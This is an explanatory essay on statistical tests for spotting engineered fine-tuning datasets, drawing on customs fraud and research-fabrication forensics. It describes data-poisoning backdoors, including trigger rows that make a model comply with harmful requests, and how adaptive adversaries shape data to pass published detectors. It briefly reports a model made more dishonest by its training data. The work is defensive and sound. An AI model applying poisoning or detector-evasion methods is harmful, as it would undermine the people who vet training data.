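# Statistical forensics for detecting engineered training datasets before fine-tuning

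## Engineered datasets and how a forensic test works

Statistical forensics uses statistical tests to find data that someone has invented, altered or selected in order to mislead. Auditors apply such tests to accounts and customs declarations, and scientists to one another's results. Training data for artificial intelligence are a newer target. Anyone who controls the data a model learns from can influence how the model behaves. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack through training data to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. A test that worked on the data alone would give a warning before any model had learned from them.

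A language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. Some fine-tuning uses an instruction dataset, which pairs prompts with the responses the model should give. One row might pair the prompt "Explain to a child why the sky is blue" with the response "Sunlight mixes many colours, and air scatters the blue part most, so blue light reaches you from all over the sky." A task dataset pairs inputs with correct labels or answers for a single task. A row in a dataset for judging product reviews might pair "The battery died within a week" with the label "negative". Training on either kind of dataset makes the model more likely to produce the second half of a row when given the first.

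The model can also learn things that aren't stated in any row of its training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where fine-tuning changed behaviour far from the subject of the data. For instance, a model fine-tuned on outdated bird names answered as though it were the nineteenth century. An engineered dataset is one that somebody wrote, altered or selected to give a model a behaviour its user does not expect.

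Buyers have reason to worry about this because much fine-tuning data comes from outside. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often gather it from contractors, whose staff an adversary could join. They add that the practical feasibility of this route is less well studied than that of planting text on the public web. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries treat third-party data as suspect by default. They advise data consumers to verify a dataset before taking it in, and to look for anomalies and clean the data before every fine-tuning run. They also recommend digital signatures, which show that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it, but can't reveal manipulation by the publisher before signing.

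Checking the finished model instead of the dataset can miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or pattern, called the trigger. An evaluator who never uses the trigger will see a normal model. By the time the finished model can be checked, the buyer has also paid for the training and may have built other models on top of it.

### Four kinds of manipulation

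The most studied manipulation is the planted example. The manipulator writes or alters some rows and mixes these poisoned examples into an otherwise honest dataset. To measure how many are needed, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch and planted documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The result also held in fine-tuning, where planted rows taught a model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger followed them. Whether the model learned this backdoor depended on the number of planted rows and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

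This is bad news for any test that works on averages. Suppose 10% of honest rows have some feature, say a common phrase, and all 250 planted rows have it. In a set of 10,000 rows the planted ones raise the expected count by 225, against chance variation of about 30, so the count lies 7.5 standard deviations above normal. In a set of a million rows they still add 225, but chance variation is now 300, and a deviation of 0.75 is nothing. The manipulator's effort stayed the same while the signal shrank with the square root of the dataset's size. (A string that honest rows never contain would stand out at any size, provided the tester knew to look for it.)

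A manipulator can also change the labels and leave the inputs alone, so that a spam message is labelled "legitimate". *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that this leaves no visible artefact in the input. Only the pairing of input and label is wrong, so a tester needs some independent idea of the right label to detect it. Making a classifier useless this way may require flipping a large share of the labels, according to NIST, and ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal the damage. Causing errors on a few chosen inputs takes far fewer flips. In an instruction dataset, the equivalent is a changed response, such as a false statement in place of a true one.

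A manipulator can also avoid false rows entirely by making a skewed selection of genuine examples. Someone with a large archive of honest financial advice, for instance, could keep mostly the answers that favour one product. The skew can be harder to spot than that. Ye and colleagues describe earlier work that picked rows from an existing dataset that were each only slightly linked to a target concept but together had a large effect on the model.

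The last kind is a pattern spread over the whole set, where the manipulator rewrites or generates every row so that each carries a little of the influence. Ye and colleagues cite a method that rewrites harmless data, then uses language models as judges to remove any row that hints at the purpose. Other researchers have passed on a preference for an animal to a model using only number sequences. Skewed selections and spread patterns are both structural manipulation, meaning that the influence lies in the pattern across many examples, each of which may look normal alone.

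*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) instead divides attacks into five groups, with separate groups for altering style and removing training data, and warns that one attack may belong to several. The categories above can also overlap, since a planted example can carry a false label. They are useful for forensics because each kind leaves its evidence in a different place: in the row itself, in the relationship between the row's two halves, or only in the collection as a whole.

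### The parts of a test

A forensic test has four parts. The null model describes how honest data would look, and the statistic is a number computed from the suspect data. The tester uses reference data, which they believe is genuine, to estimate or check the null model, and calls the suspect data anomalous if the statistic crosses a threshold. A case from a radiation biology laboratory illustrates all four.

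Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, examined the notebooks of one laboratory worker. The notebooks recorded cell colony counts in triples, one count for each of three identically treated dishes, and later analysis used only the mean of each triple. Pitt and Hill reasoned that somebody inventing such data would start from the mean he wanted, record it as one count, and get the other two by adding and subtracting roughly equal amounts. So their statistic was the number of triples that contain their own rounded mean.

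For the null model they treated the three counts as independent draws from one Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many random events fall in a fixed space or time. The chance that such a triple contains its own mean depends on the average count. It peaks at about 0.40 when the average is 3, and falls below 0.14 when the average is 100. Pitt and Hill did not know the true averages, so they gave the worker the benefit of the doubt and used 0.42 throughout, higher than any value the model allows. With 1,343 triples that predicts about 564 containing their mean. The notebooks had 690. The probability of so many is

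$$P(K \ge 690) = \sum_{k=690}^{1343} \binom{1343}{k}\, 0.42^{k}\, 0.58^{\,1343-k} < 2.85 \times 10^{-12},$$

far below any customary threshold, and the real figure must be smaller still because 0.42 is too generous.

The reference data came from nine colleagues in the same laboratory, who followed the same or similar protocols, and from three outside laboratories. In the other investigators' colony counts, 109 of 572 triples (19%) contained their own mean, compared with 51% of the suspect's. I doubt the case would stand without the reference data.

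 A formula can misdescribe how honest counts behave, and the colleagues' notebooks are the check that this one does not.

The statistic in this case depends on a guess about how the forger worked, and such a guess is hard to avoid. NIST similarly reports that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. A tester always looks for a particular kind of manipulation, even if only implicitly.

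Tests also differ in whether they score individual rows or the whole dataset. An example-level test scores each row, and suits planted examples that look odd or labels that do not fit. It is little use against a skewed selection, where every row is genuine and should pass. A dataset-level test computes one statistic for the whole collection, as Pitt and Hill did, and can detect a shift too small to notice in any row. However, it does not identify which rows to remove, and the 250 planted rows in a million can have too little effect on the statistic to be detected.

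### Testing many features

A tester who does not know which features were manipulated will test many of them, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If $m$ independent features are all honest and the tester flags any with a p-value below $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false flag is $1-(1-\alpha)^m$. For 100 features at the 1% level, that chance is 63%. Testing each of 20,000 words in an honest instruction dataset at the same level would flag about 200 of them.

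The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. For 20,000 words, the 1% level becomes 0.00005%, and a word has to deviate by about 4.9 standard deviations instead of 2.3. This removes false alarms but also misses weak patterns. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times $\alpha/m$, and flags everything up to and including that one. This limits the expected share of flags that are false, which suits a tester who will read the flagged features by hand.

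Neither correction works if the tester doesn't count every test. Someone who scrolls through a dataset, notices something strange and tests only that has in effect tested everything that could have looked strange. Pitt and Hill first noticed their patterns in a few of the worker's datasets, then looked for them in his other datasets and in his colleagues' datasets. Their probability is also small enough to remain significant after almost any correction. Even if they had tried a million other patterns without reporting them, the corrected probability would be about three in a million. A buyer with a less extreme result can split the dataset at random, search one half for oddities, and test only those oddities on the other half.

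### What a low p-value proves

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null model is true. It is not the probability that the data are genuine, and it does not measure intent. A low value means that the data fit the null model badly, which could be due to manipulation, a clerical error, an unusual source, or an incorrect null model. Pitt and Hill accept a significant result as convincing evidence of fabrication only "in the absence of any alternative explanation". In *Tools of the data detective*, a review of forensic methods in psychology, Crone and Green (2025) take the stricter view that an anomaly alone shows only that misconduct might exist.

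This problem is worse for training data because the datasets are so large. If 10.0% of reference rows have a feature and 10.1% of the rows in a new dataset of two million have it, the difference is 4.7 standard deviations, with a p-value around one in a million. Yet it might come only from a different mix of topics. With that many rows, almost any two datasets show statistically significant differences even if neither was engineered, so the size of the difference deserves at least as much attention as the p-value.

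Harmful effects do not prove intent either. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that made the model more dishonest after deployment, though no one had manipulated the data. The main difficulty for a university deciding whether to dismiss someone is that an anomaly does not prove intent. A buyer is in an easier position because he can decline a dataset, or ask the seller about it, without proving that anyone meant harm. He would also want to know about data that is harmful by accident, as the business dataset was.

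### Base rates

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose a buyer screens 1,000 datasets, of which 10 are engineered. The test has a true positive rate of 50%, so it flags half of the engineered ones, and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags one honest dataset in a hundred. It will flag 5 engineered datasets and about 10 honest ones. Of the 15 or so on the buyer's desk, a third are engineered. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the share of engineered datasets, the probability that a flagged dataset is engineered is

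$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34.$$

| Engineered, per 1,000 | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1% | 14.9 | 34% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 19.9 | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 6.0 | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 10.5 | 5% |

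Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten improves the reliability of a flag much more than catching every engineered dataset does. This is one reason forensic testers in science set stricter thresholds than the usual 5%; Crone and Green call false positives "disastrous" in that setting. But the strict test in the third row still misses half of the engineered datasets. A pass is only weak evidence that a dataset is clean. In the original example, 5 of the 985 datasets that pass are engineered, so a pass lowers the probability that a dataset is engineered from 1% to about 0.5%.

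The 1% is an assumption. Science has at least a rough figure, since Crone and Green cite a review of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to misconduct. A buyer of training data has to guess, and the last row of the table shows how much the result depends on that guess.

Example-level tests have the same problem on a larger scale. In a dataset of 2.27 million rows with 250 planted ones, a test with the same two rates would flag about 22,800 rows, of which 125 would be planted. Deleting all 22,800 might be acceptable, since the buyer would lose only 1% of the data, but the other 125 planted rows would remain.

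### Synthetic data as normal practice

The number 2.27 million comes from a real, honest dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of language models and their training data, including the 2,268,468 examples that taught one of the smaller models to reason before answering. Models wrote most of the responses in those examples. The developers collected prompts from many public sources and had two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generate much of the reasoning and many of the answers. For programming problems, they generated up to 16 responses per prompt and filtered them for correctness, using test cases that another model had written.

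The analogy with science fails here because making up data is an ordinary way to produce fine-tuning datasets. Crone and Green define data fabrication as the intentional creation of new, false data to produce a desired outcome. In science, inventing measurements is itself the offence, so a test only has to show that a scientist made up the numbers. The *Olmo 3* dataset has text that no person wrote, prompts that recur with different answers, and rows that were kept because they had the right outcome, each of which would be grounds for an investigation in a clinical trial.

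*Olmo 3* is not unusual. Synthetic data are "particularly well-established" in this stage of training, according to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), because human annotation is costly or slow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the same shift from human-curated to model-generated instruction data. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), models trained on synthetic examples clearly outperformed models trained on the same number of original ones. The scale is also growing, and *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a procedure that turns web documents into billions of synthetic instruction-answer pairs.

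Showing that training data are artificial is not evidence that anyone manipulated them, though if the seller promised human-written text, it does prove that the seller misdescribed the data. The null model therefore has to describe unmanipulated synthetic data, and the reference data have to come from a process similar to the one that produced the dataset being tested. A test calibrated on human writing would flag nearly every modern instruction dataset, and one calibrated on a single model's output might flag an unmanipulated dataset from another model just because the two models write differently.

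The two million rows of the *Olmo 3* data include 290 prompts about the model's own identity, which the developers added to give the model a specific behaviour. That number is close to the 250 documents that sufficed for a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The identity prompts differ from a backdoor in that the developers listed them openly and users would expect the result, but no statistic computed from the rows can measure either difference.

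### Three manipulators

How useful a forensic test is depends on who engineered the dataset. The easiest person to catch doesn't know about the test. He works in whatever way is convenient, and his habits leave patterns in the data, like the means in the laboratory notebooks. Most forensic successes in science are against people like this.

An adaptive adversary is a manipulator who knows the test and shapes the data to pass it. NIST classes such attacks as "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the whole system, including its defences. To pass, the adversary must make the feature that the test measures fit the null model. This rules out the convenient method of engineering the data and limits how strongly the data can influence the model, so the attack may need more rows or have a weaker effect. A trace can remain in anything the test does not measure, particularly in relations between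 features, because matching one distribution is much easier than matching how several features vary together.

The third manipulator can run the test repeatedly before handing over the data, perhaps because the tester published it as software, and he doesn't need to understand how it works. If the test flags half of engineered datasets, and each new version is an independent draw, the chance that it flags all of ten versions is about one in a thousand. Even at a true positive rate of 99%, he needs only a hundred attempts on average. This takes computing time, plus the work of confirming that the version that passed still has the intended effect. The reported p-value also no longer has its usual meaning, because the tester sees only the best of many attempts.

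Ye and colleagues searched automatically for datasets that would change a model's behaviour while looking ordinary to language models acting as judges. They expected the search to find data that fooled these judges without being truly inconspicuous, so they scored the results again with stronger judges that the search had not used, and kept 6,575 datasets. On a sample, researchers still picked the right behaviour in 63% of trials and a leading language model did so in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same precaution works for a buyer, whose tester can keep some statistics and reference data private and use them only on datasets that have passed the public test.

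Published detection rates mostly measure how well tests catch the first manipulator, so readers should discount them. Crone and Green observe that many tests for fabricated research came from particular cases where someone was already under suspicion, and may not generalise to other cases. In machine learning, NIST finds that new defences often look very powerful and then quickly fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen. It recommends that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it.

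## Leading digits in customs declarations

Importers pay duty on the value they declare, so some have a reason to declare a false one. Customs services can investigate only a small share of declarations. To choose which traders to investigate, they can check the first digits of all the values a trader has declared, which in honest trade often follow a pattern called Benford's law. Statisticians at the European Commission and two Italian universities have also designed tests for traders who deliberately imitate this pattern, which makes customs a good case for studying how forensic tests perform against an adversary who adapts.

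### Benford's law

The leading digit of a number is its first digit other than zero, so 2,019 and 0.02019 both have the leading digit 2. Under Benford's law, the probability that a number has the leading digit $d$ is

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(\frac{d+1}{d}\right),$$

which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2, and only 4.6% for 9.

The reason is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. A price has to double to get from 100 to 200, but needs to rise by only a ninth to get from 900 to 1,000. On the logarithmic scale, the first of these stretches takes up 30.1% of the distance between 100 and 1,000, and the second takes up 4.6%. If values spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, each stretch gets roughly its share of them. Berger and Hill (2019), in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law*, give the exact condition: a variable follows the law if and only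 if the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Multiplying every value by a constant merely shifts the logarithms, so converting euros to dollars leaves the digit frequencies unchanged. (The review by Crone and Green lists a lack of this scale invariance among the law's limitations, but Berger and Hill's theorem shows the opposite.)

Many genuine datasets don't follow Benford's law. For example, nearly all adult heights in centimetres begin with 1. No uniform, normal or exponential distribution fits the law exactly. In simulations reported in *The Newcomb-Benford Law in Its Relation to Some Common Distributions* (Formann, 2010), distributions with a long right tail were compatible with the law, but symmetric ones were not.

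Customs values are a promising case because each is a price multiplied by a quantity, and a trader who deals in many goods mixes many different distributions. Cerioli, Barabesi and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Newcomb–Benford law and the detection of frauds in international trade* by simulating honest traders, drawing prices and quantities from a year of Italian customs declarations. They set their test to flag 1% of honest traders. It flagged 1.0% of those with 500 transactions in 500 products, but 13.2% of those with 500 transactions in a single product.

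More transactions per trader did not lower the false positive rate. Single-product traders with 50 transactions had a rate of 5.3%, because the small sample gave the test less power to detect that their honest values departed from Benford's law. As a rule of thumb, Cerioli and colleagues would use the law only if a trader's number of products is at least a fifth of its number of transactions. For other traders, they replaced Benford's law with a null model simulated from honest trade in the same goods, which brought the false positive rate back to about 1%.

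### The first-digit test

The standard test compares the observed count $O_d$ of each leading digit with the count that the law predicts for $n$ values:

$$Q_1 = \sum_{d=1}^{9} \frac{(O_d - nP(d))^2}{nP(d)}.$$

If the values follow the law, $Q_1$ has approximately a chi-square distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, so it averages 8 and exceeds 20.1 only 1% of the time.

Suppose a trader has declared 1,000 values, of which 700 are genuine and 300 are inventions that use all nine leading digits equally often. Leaving chance variation aside, the counts would be:

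| Leading digit | Predicted | Observed | Contribution to $Q_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301.0 | 244 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 176.1 | 157 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 124.9 | 121 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 101 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 79.2 | 89 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 66.9 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 58.0 | 74 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 69 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 45.8 | 65 | 8.1 |

The total is 35.7, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Most of it comes from too few ones and too many eights and nines.

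The chance of detecting fraud depends heavily on how many values a trader invents and how their digits are distributed. In simulations by Cerioli and colleagues, traders with 200 transactions who faked a fifth of them with evenly spread digits had a 6% to 10% chance of being caught. Faking half raised that to about 80%. But if the fakes all shared the same first two digits, traders who faked only a fifth were caught 97% of the time. Such clusters are common in practice, since a trader who wants to stay below a duty threshold tends to declare values just under it.

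The test has also had some success on real traders. Investigators had found two fraudulent declarations by an Italian importer with 648 transactions in 38 products. Plots of value against quantity showed no clear anomaly, but the importer's first-digit statistic was 62.6, above the cut-off of 27.3 from simulated honest traders. In a small benchmark from another EU country, a version of the test flagged five fraudulent traders and none that auditors had cleared.

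Outside customs, the test has had mixed results. Crone and Green report that it missed meaningless numbers that people invented but detected invented regression coefficients. In one experiment on invented psychology data, digit tests did no better than chance. Lazebnik and Gorlitsky (2023), in *Can We Mathematically Spot Possible Manipulation of Results in Research Manuscripts*, adapted Benford's law to the means, standard deviations and regression coefficients reported in papers. They added noise to 50 of 100 public datasets, and their method caught 36 of the altered datasets and wrongly flagged 7 of the others. If 2% of papers contained altered results, only about one in ten of the papers flagged by a test with those rates would be among them.

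They then applied the method to 100 economics papers and described the results as alarming. At confidence levels of 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98%, it flagged 12, 8, 6, 3 and 2 papers respectively. If these behave like ordinary confidence levels, 100 honest papers would produce about 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 flags, so the results are not evidence of manipulation.

### Traders who imitate the law

A trader who knows about the first-digit test can make his leading digits conform to Benford's law. Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, call this the manipulated-Benford model. It describes a number's significand, which is the number rescaled to lie between 1 and 10, so that 3,470 becomes 3.47. The digit before the decimal point follows Benford's law exactly, and the fraction after it comes independently from some other source. The first-digit test can't detect this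 manipulation, however large the sample.

The later digits can expose the trader because Benford's law constrains them too. The law implies sum-invariance, which means that the significands of all values beginning with 1 should add up to about the same total as those of all values beginning with 2, and so on through 9. According to *n-digit Benford converges to Benford* (2016), the accounting researcher Mark Nigrini first noticed this in large collections of data, and Allaart later proved that the full property, which covers every opening string of digits, is equivalent to the law.

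The proof for first digits takes one line. Under the law, the significand $s$ has probability density $C/s$ with $C = \log_{10} e \approx 0.434$, so the expected contribution of leading digit $d$ is

$$\int_d^{d+1} s \cdot \frac{C}{s}\, ds = C.$$

This average is taken over all values, counting any value with a different leading digit as zero. For 1,000 values, the total for each leading digit should be about 434. About 301 values begin with 1 and average 1.44, while about 46 begin with 9 and average 9.49, so the two groups have about the same total.

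If a trader gets the first digits right but spreads the later digits evenly, his values beginning with 1 average 1.5 instead of 1.44, so they contribute $0.301 \times 1.5 = 0.452$ instead of 0.434. Values beginning with 2 contribute $0.176 \times 2.5 = 0.440$, and those beginning with 9 contribute 0.435, which is very close to the expected 0.434. Most of the evidence is therefore in the values beginning with 1, where Benford's law skews second digits most strongly toward small values.

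This excess is easier to detect when the number of values beginning with 1 is held fixed. In 1,000 values, the total for leading digit 1 is about 17 too high. That looks ordinary because the total has a standard deviation of about 21, mainly because the number of values beginning with 1 varies. With that number fixed at 301, the standard deviation falls to about 5, and the excess is 3.5 standard deviations.

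One of the new tests uses the same idea. Barabesi and colleagues already had a statistic, $Q_2$, that measures how far the nine averages lie from 0.434. They found that subtracting the first-digit statistic, $Q_1$, gives a difference, $Q_\Delta = Q_2 - Q_1$, that mostly reflects the later digits. When the data follow the law, large values of $Q_\Delta$ are almost unrelated to $Q_1$.

A second test ignores the first digit and examines only the fraction. Under Benford's law, small fractions are somewhat more common than large ones, with a density that falls from 1.23 near 0 to 0.84 near 1. The test statistic is the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions. A combined test uses the smaller of the two p-values and corrects for running two tests.

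In simulations with conforming first digits and evenly spread later digits, the tests caught these shares of manipulated samples, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Values | First digits ($Q_1$) | Sum-invariance ($Q_2$) | Fraction | Difference ($Q_\Delta$) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 6% | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| 500 | 1% | 24% | 36% | 60% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 62% | 71% | 92% | 90% |

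The first-digit test flags manipulated samples no more often than honest ones. The new tests do much better but need many values. They can still fail if the later digits come from a source that is close to Benford's law. For one such source, a wide lognormal distribution, the fraction test detected 10.5% of manipulated samples of 500 values and $Q_\Delta$ detected 1.8%.

Drawing the later digits from a genuine Benford variable, but independently of the first digit, would still leave a faint trace. In real Benford data, the first digit and the fraction have a correlation of 0.056, which independent drawing removes. A test of that correlation at the 1% level would need about 2,100 values to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

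### Two traders who passed

Barabesi and colleagues then applied the tests to traders whom investigators in an EU country were already examining. Operator A had declared 290 distinct values. The first-digit test gave a p-value of about 0.6, and a test of the first two digits together gave 0.19, so neither would have given an auditor reason to look further. Among the older tests, only $Q_2$ gave a low p-value, below 0.01. The p-value for $Q_\Delta$ was below 0.0001.

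Operator B had 2,298 distinct values and passed every older test, including $Q_2$, with p-values above 0.15. It failed the fraction test, with a p-value of about 0.002, and the combined test, with 0.004. However, B's number of products was only about 5% of its number of transactions, far below the one-fifth rule, so Benford's law may be the wrong null model for this trader even without fraud. B's failure is therefore weaker evidence than A's. Barabesi and colleagues find it puzzling that B's first digits fit the law.

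Neither case is confirmed fraud. Barabesi and colleagues say lawful features of a trader's business might explain the digits, and they leave verification to the authorities.

Rounding is one innocent explanation they could rule out. The combined test flags every honest sample of 500 values if all the values have only two significant digits, but about 2% of samples if they have three. They therefore rounded their simulated honest data the same way as each trader's real data before calculating p-values.

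### Numbers in a task dataset

Digit tests could apply to any task dataset with enough numbers, such as prices in product listings, amounts in invoices or physical measurements. Crone and Green's requirements also apply: continuous quantities with a true zero, a wide range, little rounding, and at least 250 observations. Prices may not suit the test, because shops often choose endings such as .99. A digit test is of little use for arithmetic problems, where a buyer can recompute the answers, and more useful where nobody can check the individual numbers.

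Benford's law will often be the wrong null model here. For *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) built a legitimate dataset that departs from the law by design, a set of arithmetic problems whose answers contain every digit equally often. Language models produced too many small digits on these problems, and the digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of the kind of text they are trained on followed Benford's law closely. Mistral-7B, a model that is weak by current standards, often wrote the digit 1 more than 12% of the time when 10% was correct. When it made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small, in a pattern close to Benford's.

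A language model's made-up numbers may therefore pass a digit test more easily than a person's. As with other synthetic data, a fair test compares them with unmanipulated output from a similar generator. The number sequences that passed on a preference for an animal, for example, should be compared with sequences that the same model wrote when it did not have the preference.

Digit tests, like other dataset-level tests, do not help detect a few poisoned examples. In a dataset of a million rows, 250 planted rows with evenly spread leading digits raise $Q_1$ by only about 0.025.

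### Word frequencies

Benford's law applies to numbers, but most instruction datasets consist of text. The nearest equivalent for words is Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. A plot of log frequency against log rank is then a straight line with a slope of about −1.

Zipf's law is a much worse null model for text than Benford's law is for customs data. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three precise versions of the law on 31,075 texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library. The best version fitted about 40% of them at the 5% significance level, so a forensic test based on it would flag roughly 60% of genuine texts.

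Random text can also come close to Zipf's law. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (Berman, 2025) derives a Zipf-like curve for letters and spaces typed at random. *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) does distinguish random text from real text, using three stricter tests. But it compares random text with real texts rather than with the ideal law, so the method again depends on reference data.

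Text from language models differs only slightly from human text in its word frequencies. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, compared nine human collections with model-written counterparts. The model-written text had a flatter slope among the 2,000 most common words in eight of the nine comparisons, and a steeper slope among rarer words in all nine. The largest change among common words was from 1.06 to 0.95 (ignoring the minus sign). The human collections ranged from 0.87 to 1.07, so a buyer can't tell whether text with a slope of 0.95 is model-written without knowing the usual slope for human text on the same subject.

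Phrases distinguish model text from human text better than single words do. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared eight million words of human text with eight million from various models. The curves for single words looked similar, but the models reused phrases much more. The human text had 89 different four-word phrases for every 100 in the running text, compared with 69 in the model text. "One of the most" appeared 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the model text.

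*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) seems to point the opposite way. It reports that the vocabulary of model-written documents is two standard deviations more diverse than that of human-written ones. Both findings can be true if models vary their words within a document but write documents that resemble one another. In that case, repetition across rows is the better measure for a dataset. As the title indicates, the footprint is not consistent when a model edits a person's text, which makes altered rows harder to find.

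Ordinary filtering can also hide much of the difference. In an experiment in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), repeated training on model output lowered the Zipf exponent from 1.08 in human text to 0.82 after ten generations, but only to 0.97 with a quality filter.

Even a perfect test of this kind would establish only that a model wrote the text, which is normal for instruction data.

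### Once a test is public

In 2018, Cerioli and colleagues warned that no statistical procedure could have much power against fabrication that preserves Benford's law. The 2025 tests are consistent with this warning, because they work when a manipulator makes the first digits conform but preserves only that part of the law. A manipulator who knows about the tests has to make more of the distribution conform, which leaves him less freedom in choosing values. For example, a trader who wants most of his declarations just below a duty threshold can't also have the right mix of leading digits within that narrow range. The relation between the digits remains to be tested, as does the relation between the values and the rest of the declaration, such as quantities and goods.

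Leading-digit tests cannot detect an error that multiplies every value by the same factor, because scale invariance means the digit frequencies do not change. This applies to both customs declarations and measurements in a task dataset. Only outside information, such as market prices for the same goods, can reveal the error.

Passing a test therefore clears a dataset only of the departures that the test measures. Analysts can always check another summary of the distribution, but each additional test requires enough data to detect a fainter trace, plus a correction for the extra test. A test also loses much of its value when manipulators learn of it. Barabesi and colleagues have published their code so that other researchers can check their results, but manipulators can also use it to test their own data. Lazebnik and Gorlitsky list the publication of their method among its limitations.

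## Impossible averages and duplicated records in psychology and surveys

Honest data can depart from Benford's law, so a failed digit test can always have an innocent explanation. Psychologists have a check with a firmer null model, because averaging a given number of whole numbers can produce only certain values. Survey researchers look for pairs of respondents who gave almost the same answers, but this check has proved much harder to calibrate. Both checks have counterparts for training data.

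### The GRIM test

Suppose 25 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the possible means are 0.04 apart. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so a paper that reports a mean of 3.47 contains an error.

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, introduced this check, whose name stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". If $N$ people give whole-number answers and the authors round the mean $M$ to $D$ decimals, $M$ is possible only if some whole number $S$ satisfies

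$$\left(M - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-D}\right)N \;\le\; S \;<\; \left(M + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-D}\right)N.$$

For a mean of 3.47 and 25 answers, this interval runs from 86.625 to 86.875 and contains no whole number. Its width is $N/10^D$, so with two decimals and 100 or more answers it always contains a whole number, and every mean passes. With fewer answers, the test catches a randomly mistyped mean with a probability of about $1 - N/100$, which is 75% for 25 answers and 25% for 75. The chance of catching at least one error rises when a paper has several, and six wrong means, each from 75 answers, would all pass only 18% of the time.

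Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. Only 71 had suitable data, and 36 of those seemed to contain at least one impossible mean. They requested the data for the 21 most worrying articles and could check nine, all of which had reporting errors. The causes were mostly mundane, such as wrong sample sizes, numbers copied incorrectly, and a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. In one of the nine, Brown and Heathers had also mistakenly treated a score as a single rating when it was the average of several, which allows means that are closer together.

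*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes the same mistake in a dispute over whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic judged some means in the original studies impossible after assuming that each participant gave one whole-number rating. The researchers replied that they had averaged two or three ratings per participant, and the larger divisor made some of those means possible. Rounding can also mislead. A mean of 3.4 from 16 answers is possible if it was rounded to one decimal place, but a mean of 3.40 is impossible. The arithmetic is certain, but a tester can rely on it only if he knows what the researchers averaged, how many answers they had and how they rounded.

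### Standard deviations and rebuilt data

A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations. The squares of whole-number answers also add up to a whole number, and this sum is odd whenever the total of the answers is odd, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even. For 25 answers with a mean of 3.48, the total is 87, so the sum of squares $Q$ must be odd. The standard deviation is

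$$s = \sqrt{\frac{Q - 87^2/25}{24}},$$

which rounds to 1.19 for $Q = 337$ and 1.23 for $Q = 339$. A paper that reports 1.20, 1.21 or 1.22 with this mean and sample size is therefore wrong.

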